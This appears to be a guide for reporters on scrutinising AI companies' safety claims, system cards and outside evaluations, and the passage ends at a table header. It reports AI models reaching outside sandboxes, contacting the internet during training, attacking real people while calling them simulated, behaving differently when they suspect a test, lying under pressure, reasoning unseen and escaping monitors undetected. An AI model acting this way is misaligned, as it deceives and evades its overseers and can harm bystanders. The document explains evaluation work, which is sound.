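- What result would show the claim to be false?

A checkable version, with invented figures, might read, "In October tests, version 2 with its standard filters answered fewer than 5% of our 400 requests for help with biological weapons, compared with 20% for version 1." Someone who had the 400 requests could use them to prove the claim wrong if it were false.

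Whether a claim can be proved false often depends on small words. If a company says it monitors all internal use of a model, one unmonitored session refutes the claim. If it says it monitors "most" use, an outsider would need to count every session to check. If it says it monitors use "where appropriate", the company gets to decide what counts as a failure.

### Sorting OpenAI's statement on frontier risk

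OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company handles its strongest models from training to public release. The post followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), follows the post through three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. OpenAI relies on four overlapping protections, whose importance varies by stage: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The table sorts some of the main statements by who could check them.

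| OpenAI's statement, in paraphrase | Who could check it | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| We publish a system card for our most advanced models | Anyone, on the day of release | A release without a card |
| Outsiders test our most capable models before release | Anyone, if OpenAI names the testers | Named testers who say they never had the model |
| Only vetted specialists get certain high-level cyber and biology abilities | Anyone, in part, by applying | An applicant with no credentials who gets in |
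| We train frontier models without an internet connection | An evaluator who can inspect the network | A training job that reaches an outside address |
| We monitor all internal use of frontier models with tools | An evaluator with the logs | One session missing from the logs |
| A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage | An evaluator with the review records | A model that moved first |
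| We can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds | An evaluator who can order a halt | Output in the 36th second |
| Our layers are designed so that if one fails, others prevent harm, limit it or alert us | Nobody, as worded | Nothing, because a failure would not disprove the intention |
| We disclose failures of our safeguards where possible and appropriate | Nobody, as worded | Nothing, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate |

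Most of the statements that anyone can check are about whether something exists, not how good it is. The claims that matter most for safety are in the middle of the table, and for these a member of the public can only ask whether an evaluator has checked them.

The 35-second halt is a good example of a claim written so that it can be checked. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post about the system that does the halting, states that the system stops model output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene" and covers every job on the company's research infrastructure that runs a model. An evaluator therefore knows when the 35 seconds begin and which jobs to test, and could pick jobs at random, order halts without warning and time them. OpenAI also says that output stops if Control Room breaks down, which the evaluator could test by switching the system off. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay exists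 because the system briefly stores each job's permission to run instead of checking it continuously, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

However, the figure covers only the time after a person or program decides to stop the model, and the slow part may come earlier. On September 20, a model in training exploited a badly configured part of OpenAI's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. (OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1.) A faster switch would have shortened only whatever part of that delay came after the decision to stop the job. OpenAI now says that its system stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This should remove the wait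 for a human in that situation, but not the time needed for detection.

Many agents working together can also do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI's post mentions that it once set 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem. If a group that size misbehaved, it could do about 97 hours' worth of combined work between the order to stop and the halt. Stopping a model's output also does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started on another machine. An accurate headline would be "OpenAI says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to." The headline "OpenAI can stop a rogue AI in 35 seconds" wrongly implies that the 35 seconds start when the model misbehaves, and it presents an untested figure as fact.

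Vague statements can't be tested as written, so the best response is to write a specific version and ask whether the company will agree to it. For disclosure, that might be "We will publish, within 30 days, an account of every case in which a model in training reaches the internet." If OpenAI agrees, the public has a claim it can check, at least when an incident becomes known by another route. If OpenAI says that 30 days is too short or that publishing some cases would help attackers, the reporter has learned the limits of what it will commit to disclosing.

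Readers can break down a promise by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, in the same way. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI will "slow or stop" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". The sentence gives no test for what is unacceptable, but it refers to the company's Preparedness Framework, which a fair reader would check before calling the promise empty.

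Technical terms can also make a plan sound like an achievement. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers some early guidelines for them. A reporter who read only the title might think OpenAI had met the standard of proof required of aircraft makers, which OpenAI said would be hard to match.

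### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A claim can pass most of these tests and still leave readers badly informed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The claim gives a number for a known period, and a measurement of two or more would show it to be false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the statement to investors, and anyone comparing that story with the report, as the health researchers compared news with journal papers, would have found no exaggeration.

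METR had also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures and found a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

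The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic built its own warning threshold around a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in July. The company must observe or expect its models' abilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution is the cause, rather than, say, a larger supply of chips. The sentence about a factor of two therefore implied, without mentioning the threshold, that the company had not reached it.

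METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws two separate conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The headline "Evaluator contradicts Anthropic on safety" would therefore be false, while "Evaluator agrees with Anthropic that risk is low" would omit the more important conclusion.

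Anthropic could already have passed the threshold, as an example with made-up percentages shows. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 60% chance that its estimate was too high. That would leave a 40% chance that the true figure was higher than the estimate. Because the estimate was just below two and nobody can measure such things to within a few hundredths, most of that 40% would apply to figures above two as well. Similar percentages would give the same result, so "not yet by a factor of 2" presented a conclusion that was only somewhat more likely than not as if it were a finding.

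Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its best estimate was below two, it believed the true figure was probably lower still, and a public report can't reproduce every doubt in a private one. But a reader who saw only the public sentence couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2, and a regulator would need to pay much closer attention to the first than the second. Anthropic could have fixed this by adding a clause: "our best estimate is just under two, which is our threshold, and we may already be above it." It is hard to see how that would have helped a competitor. The doubt did become public in November, though the figure may have lost some of its commercial value in those three months.

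The public wording also changed by early November, when Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors who remembered the August sentence would have thought that the company had come much closer to the threshold since then, but in August it had privately thought it might already have met it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its research on Anthropic, judged from METR's published evidence on conditions in October that the company had met the threshold.

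The baseline for a comparison also needs checking. Benzinga told readers that the work was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but the threshold compares today's progress with an earlier period. A company that had also hired more people and bought more chips could double its old pace with AI accounting for only part of the gain. The contents list of the August report also shows that Anthropic had updated the threshold for automated research since the previous edition, so anyone comparing the two reports first has to check that "below the threshold" refers to the same threshold in both.

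### Questions to send, and how to report a refusal

Questions that ask for a name, a number or a date are harder for a company's press office to answer vaguely than "Is your model safe?" The following questions apply to most announcements.

1. Which model and version does this statement cover, and which filters were switched on?
2. What did you measure, when, and who ran the test?
3. What is your best estimate, and what range do you consider plausible?
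4. Does this figure bear on a threshold in your safety framework, and how close is it?
5. What result would have led you to write the opposite?
6. Is there a fuller private version, does it state the conclusion with the same confidence, and who outside the company has read it?
7. What do "all", "most" or "where appropriate" leave out?
8. If this is a promise, on what date can the public see whether you kept it?

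The fourth and sixth questions, sent to Anthropic in August, were the most likely to bring out the missing clause. A reporter covering OpenAI's halt might ask how much of the two and a half hours on September 20 the company spent deciding to stop the job and how much it spent stopping it. Sending the same list of questions to several companies at once also helps, because one company's silence is more informative when its rivals have answered.

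When a company won't answer a question, the story can still say what the reporter asked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model. It opens with a note explaining that Anthropic could remove non-public information, that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and why Anthropic said it did so. A reporter can give the question, the reason it matters and the company's explanation in two sentences, as in this invented example: "Anthropic would not say how close its estimate was to two, the level at which its own policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated. A spokesperson said the figure was commercially sensitive."

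A reporter's description of the company's response should match what happened. "Declined to answer" means the company replied and said no. "Did not respond by Thursday" is fair only if the company had reasonable time to reply. If the deadline was short, the reporter should mention when they sent the questions. When a spokesperson answers a different question, the reporter can print the answer and add that it did not address the one asked. "Refused to deny" is best avoided because it implies something the reporter has no evidence for.

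A company's refusal to answer a question is usually weak evidence of bad news. Lawyers tell companies to say little, especially before a share sale, and press officers often don't know the answer. Refusing to reveal a harmless fact, such as the date of a test or the name of a model version, is stronger evidence. In either case, the refusal doesn't change the claim's place on the scale of evidence.

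## Reading the company's own test results

The system card may already answer a question that the press office declines to answer. But the card is long, and a nonexpert who starts on the first page will probably give up before reaching anything useful. It is easier to choose one danger, such as biological weapons, and look for seven things in order: the danger, the task the testers set, how they tried to get the model's best performance, a comparison with humans, the threshold, the result, and the reasoning that leads from the result to the claim that the model is safe.

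It helps to save a copy of the card first, because companies revise them. Anthropic changed the card for Mythos Preview, the model it kept off the general market, the day after publishing it. The company removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model.

### From the danger to the word "safe"

"Biological risk" is too broad to test, so a useful card specifies who might do what with the model's help. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and relied on safeguards to prevent it from helping with known weapons. A story saying that Anthropic had ruled out biological danger would therefore be wrong.

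Small changes to a test can change the finding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology lab procedures, using a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as an older model, o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI published its report, so OpenAI wasn't being deceptive, but a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

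Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman collected examples of this in 2025 for AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the error usually is. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests could not have established that.

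The number of attempts matters because a real user can try again. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Other relevant details are the tools the model had, how long it could work, and whether the testers fixed trivial problems such as answers in the wrong format. These details matter most when the score is low, because a low score may only show that the testers did not try hard enough, whereas a high score shows that the model can do the task.

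A score also means little without a human comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and its chart showed a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the comparison favor the model. Google's chart was accurate, but a legislator could not have learned from it that the model was performing at about the level of specialists.

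Readers should be able to see from the threshold what result would have changed the company's mind. It also helps to check the previous report, because the company may have already said that a test was no longer useful. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology questions had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. Its next report, on the Claude 4 models, listed results on those questions as below the threshold and, according to AI Lab Watch, did not mention the earlier warning.

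The next thing to look for is the company's reasoning, which is often missing. Stein-Perlman's main finding was that companies mostly did not explain why their results, many of which showed strong performance, meant that a model was safe. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with known biological threats, and that such help would put them over its "High" threshold. It supported this with four tests. o3 equalled or clearly beat the experts on three of them, and OpenAI said it was close to the ceiling of the fourth. OpenAI's report did not explain why a model with those scores was still below the threshold, or what score would have put it above. The company may have had good reasons for its judgment, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from guiding a beginner through it.

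The table compares that report with the part of the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had teams of experts work on demanding projects with the model's help and asked graders to judge the results. One project, a stand-in for weapons work, involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

| What to look for | OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
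|---|---|---|
| Danger | Helping novices make known biological weapons | Helping to make new weapons |
| Task | Four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting | Expert projects done with the model |
| Elicitation | Described only in part | Experts used the model themselves; teams reported trouble with the software around it |
| Human comparison | Expert scores | Graders' estimate that repeating the work without the model would take 15 working days |
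| Threshold | "High", with no score attached | CB-2, with no score attached |
| Result | Near the ceiling on one test, level with experts or better on three | No project scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Reasoning | None that connects the scores to the conclusion | The model overestimates how new its ideas are and misjudges which details matter |

Anthropic explains its reasoning much better in the newer report. It names the weaknesses that it thought kept the model below the threshold, so a biologist can argue that they are less serious than Anthropic believes or check whether the next model still has them. Similarly, the card for Opus 5.5 states that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model.

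The threshold is still unclear. The graders' estimate had been 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5, so it nearly doubled from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz said Anthropic should state what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's conclusion but doubted that such exercises would give advance warning of a sudden leap. The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. This may well lead to better decisions, since no single score shows whether someone could build a weapon, but it gives outsiders less to check.

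### A checklist for what is missing

Nonexperts can spot a strange number in a report more easily than a missing one. They can check for omissions using STREAM, a reporting standard that specialists from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies helped to develop, which lists what a report on a chemical or biological test should contain. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a real threat, its design and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities (elicitation), the model's performance, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

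Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight were met in full by at least one. Scores for individual tests were much lower. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk.

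None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required textbook facts or a plan.

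All three researchers who assigned these scores also helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of a good report. They sent their assessments to the companies before publishing and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of the scores. They chose unusually detailed reports, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

The 2025 scores are not a reliable description of current cards. Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and the Mythos 5.2 card fits that impression, with its graders, its comparison with an earlier model and its list of weaknesses. Its expert exercise falls outside STREAM, which so far covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method). But a reader can still apply the idea behind the missing criteria, and the newer card, like the earlier ones, doesn't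 state what result would have changed its conclusion.

Companies have a reasonable case for leaving some of this out. Details of how testers drew out a model's full abilities could help attackers or competitors, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Companies may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and it is hard to list in advance every combination of results that would be alarming.

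STREAM counts a criterion as met if a company withholds a sensitive detail but an independent party confirms that the work was sound. A company can also publish one question with the name of the virus removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, without giving away the test. Secrecy does not explain why a company would leave out facts that the test's makers have already published, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, and a company could add these in an afternoon.

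### With and without safeguards

A model can fail a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. Testers can tell which by running the test on a version without safeguards. That test also shows what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish both sets of results.

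They demonstrated this with four models from 2024. To estimate ability, they asked chemistry questions harmless enough that the models wouldn't refuse. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
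| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A reader who looked only at knowledge would think the two OpenAI models were equally dangerous. Ranking the models by compliance alone would put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would give the attacker a more knowledgeable assistant. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the first column is only an estimate of raw ability. They also did not present the exercise as a formal safety assessment.

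At the time, most companies reported either their models' abilities, tested on versions that seldom refused, or how well their safeguards worked, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only abilities, and Google reported only safeguards for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek published no safety tests for its R1 model.

The 2026 cards are more informative, but readers have to notice which version of the model each number comes from. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions, without the extra safeguards its products have. For simulated propaganda campaigns, it also tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Refusal rates from the agent tests still include refusals that come from the model's training, and scores for the helpful-only variant apply to a model that customers can't buy.

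Safeguards matter more now than they did in 2025, because companies increasingly concede that their models have dangerous abilities. OpenAI relied mainly on tests of ability when it argued that o3 was below its "High" threshold. Anthropic makes no similar claim about Opus 5.5 for known biological weapons, and OpenAI has declared Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. Any claim that these models are safe depends mainly on whether their filters and refusals work.

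Claims about safeguards can also mislead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards were just as robust. The drop in blocks is not evidence that the safeguards were as robust, because blocks would fall whether Anthropic had stopped blocking harmless requests or more attacks were getting through. Only a separate test with harmful requests could distinguish the two.

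When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. An outsider who tests the product and gets a harmless reply may therefore learn nothing about what Fable would have written.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some tests described as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In a 2024 study called *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score by combining its results on standard tests of ability. They found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. More capable models tend to do better on it because they know more facts.

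A company can therefore train a bigger model, do no new safety work and still announce better safety results. The study's title refers to this practice. Such a benchmark still has some value, since a model that makes fewer factual errors is less likely to mislead people. But because of the correlation, a higher score is poor evidence that the company put any effort into safety.

Among the other benchmarks, resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely tied to ability, and more capable models looked more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons. A reader can roughly repeat the same check by lining up a company's last few models from least to most capable. If the safety score rises at every step along with the scores for mathematics and coding, the company should be able to explain what its safety work added. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same model with and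 without the safety training in question.

The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, so its correlations may not hold for current tests. Some recent cards include safety results on which more capable models did worse. One is the low refusal rate of Opus 5.5, which was among the most capable models in its comparison. In its September 2026 card for Fable and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, meaning it more often followed instructions to lie. These results are unflattering, but they show that the tests measured something other than ability.

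### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company sends its model 300 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. The test rules out a true rate of harmful answers above about 1%, but it is compatible with any lower rate, so it doesn't show that the model never gives them. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 harmless answers in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%, which statisticians usually treat as the limit of what could plausibly be chance.

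A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run with no failures, which is three divided by the number of tries.

| Tries without a harmful answer | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | up to 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

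One harmful answer among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The true rate may be far below the limit in each case, so a fair story that says the model "could give 10,000 harmful answers" would also say that it could give none.

The rule applies only when the tries are independent. If the testers sent each of 30 requests ten times, the 300 answers may provide only slightly more information than 30 tries would, and the limit may be closer to 10%. Cards often give the number of answers more prominently than the number of different requests.

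The rule also requires future requests to resemble the ones in the test, so it fails for attackers, who will rephrase a request for a harmful answer until something works. At a true rate of 1%, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who finds a wording that works reliably can also share it, and the rate for everyone who uses it may be close to 100%, however many of the testers' own requests the model answered safely.

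For attacks, a better measure is how long a skilled person needs to break the safeguards. In December 2025 the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. A company could report the same measure in its own card.

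Records of real use can cover millions of requests that nobody designed as a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took some kinds of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored, and that the model did so to finish a user's task. That rate is low, but it could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs, and it includes only the cases that the monitoring recognised.

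Figures from small groups of people are also uncertain. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 13 of 16 participants (81%) in the bacteriophage project said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. With so few people, the true share among similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 96%. The participants were also estimating how they would have done without the model, which they never experienced.

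### When the model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, undermines this assumption. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so speeds measured next to one would be a poor guide to speeds on the rest of the road. Testers find signs of evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which may include a remark that the situation looks artificial, and by using tools that examine the model's internal activity.

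A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. Pogorelec reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in any reasonably sized test. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% amounts to two scenarios in a thousand, which is too small to call an improvement.

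The figures appear to come from Siren, a test for Anthropic. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the test gives a model a routine task and leaves a hole in the sandbox, with something outside that would help finish the work. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but misbehaved there far less often than earlier ones. If the figures do come from Siren, 3.1% is the rate at which the model misused what it found outside, and it left the sandbox much more often. It would then be a serious mistake to write "New Claude model escapes in only 3% of tests."

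The scenarios are also unusually tempting by design, so the percentages do not predict how often customers will see the same behaviour, though they are useful for comparing models. Anthropic found that simple measures, such as telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, could reduce how often models reached outside it by up to 96%.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. This figure matches the earlier 96% only by coincidence, and it is the most important one for interpreting the results. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the institute's test was not the one that produced the 3.1%. But it would be rash to assume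 that the model took Anthropic's scenarios for ordinary work.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The company found strong signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with the 96% because it counts only cases in which the thought of being tested affected what the model did, while the 96% requires only the thought.

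cheema, who wrote the analysis for the forum LessWrong, complains that the card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 test runs in which the model misbehaves 31 times, and in which it suspects a test in 960 runs and suspects nothing in the other 40. If all 31 cases of misbehaviour happened in the 40 unsuspecting runs, the model misbehaves 78% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If none of them did, the observed rate is zero, though with only 40 runs the rule of three still allows a true rate of about 7.5%. The overall figure is 3.1% either way.

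A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the British institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, so "the model knew it was a test" is a weak reason for a company to dismiss a bad result.

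Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model has worked out. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the British institute's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recognising a test is probably easier than solving such problems, so a low rate of written suspicion does not rule out suspicion that the model left unwritten.

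The same report contains a second result on Mythos 5.2 that is easy to confuse with the 3.1%. When the institute told the model to escape from its weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The version tested also had its safeguards switched off. The institute was measuring whether the model could escape when told to, while Anthropic was measuring what it did when nobody had asked it to escape, and a model can get better at escaping while becoming less inclined to do it.

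In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and listed this as a limitation of its argument. The warning is fair, but readers can't do much with it without numbers. The most useful figures to request from Anthropic are the rate of misbehaviour in runs where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, and the number of such runs. Until the company provides them, a reporter could write: "Mythos 5.2 misused files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a separate test by the British government, an earlier version of the model nearly always considered that it might be in a test, so Mythos 5.2 may behave differently in ordinary use."

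## Judging the outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can sometimes get figures that a company won't give a reporter, such as how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaved when it didn't suspect it was being tested. But "independently tested" could describe a researcher who spent an afternoon with the public chatbot or a team that spent three months inside the company. Readers need to know who chose the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could see and for how long, whether the company could block or cut the findings, and whether the evaluator was free to mention the cuts. METR puts much of this in the notes that open its publications, so reading the evaluator's own report is better than relying on the company's summary.

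### Terms that change what a test is worth

A company that picks its own evaluator can avoid a strict one. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic has a partial safeguard because its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of its risk reports.

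An evaluator can benefit from a company without charging it a fee. It might own shares in the company, hope for consulting work later or depend on it for free computing. METR accepts no money for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use.

An evaluator's access limits what it can find. Someone with only the public product can prove that a jailbreak works but can't check whether the company monitors its own staff's use of the model. Time matters most when the evaluator finds nothing, because a two-day search that turns up no serious flaw proves as little as a low score from a test that made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

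A company's right to veto reviews affects even the ones that are published. Suppose an evaluator reviews a company ten times and reaches six favourable conclusions and four critical ones. If the company blocks three of the critical reviews, the public sees seven, and 86% of them are favourable instead of 60%. Even an unused veto can benefit the company, because evaluators who want to publish have a reason to soften their text in advance.

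Redaction does less damage if the evaluator is allowed to disclose that material was removed. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish a complete report from one missing its most important findings. The best arrangement also lets the evaluator say whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. METR had both rights in its November 2026 work on Anthropic.

### Assurance levels and audit cards

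Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without verifying it.

| Level | What the auditor can vouch for | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
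| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still more of the company, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits of early 2026 therefore could not rule out serious deception. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said it expected that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Such audits are better at catching mistakes and weak arguments by a company that is basically honest. For example, METR discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

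An audit at any level can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or its filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change.

Readers often lack the facts they need to assign a level, and audit cards are meant to supply them. Staufer, Yang, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed the cards in *Audit Cards*, after interviewing people in the field and examining existing evaluation reports. Most of the reports left out important context, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had. An audit card would state and justify six things: the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the method, the resources and access, the integrity of the process, and the means of reviewing the work.

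A level is easier to put in a headline, but a single number can hide whether an evaluator had deep access to one small part of a company or shallow access to all of it. A card records the depth and breadth of access separately, so readers can weigh the trade-off themselves. Nonexperts can fill in most of a card from a published review, then ask about the boxes they can't fill.

### Two reviews of one company

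In autumn 2026, METR published two assessments of Anthropic, sixteen days apart and on very different terms. The table lists the main facts under the six headings of an audit card.

| | Misalignment review, October 20 | Acceleration assessment, November 5 |
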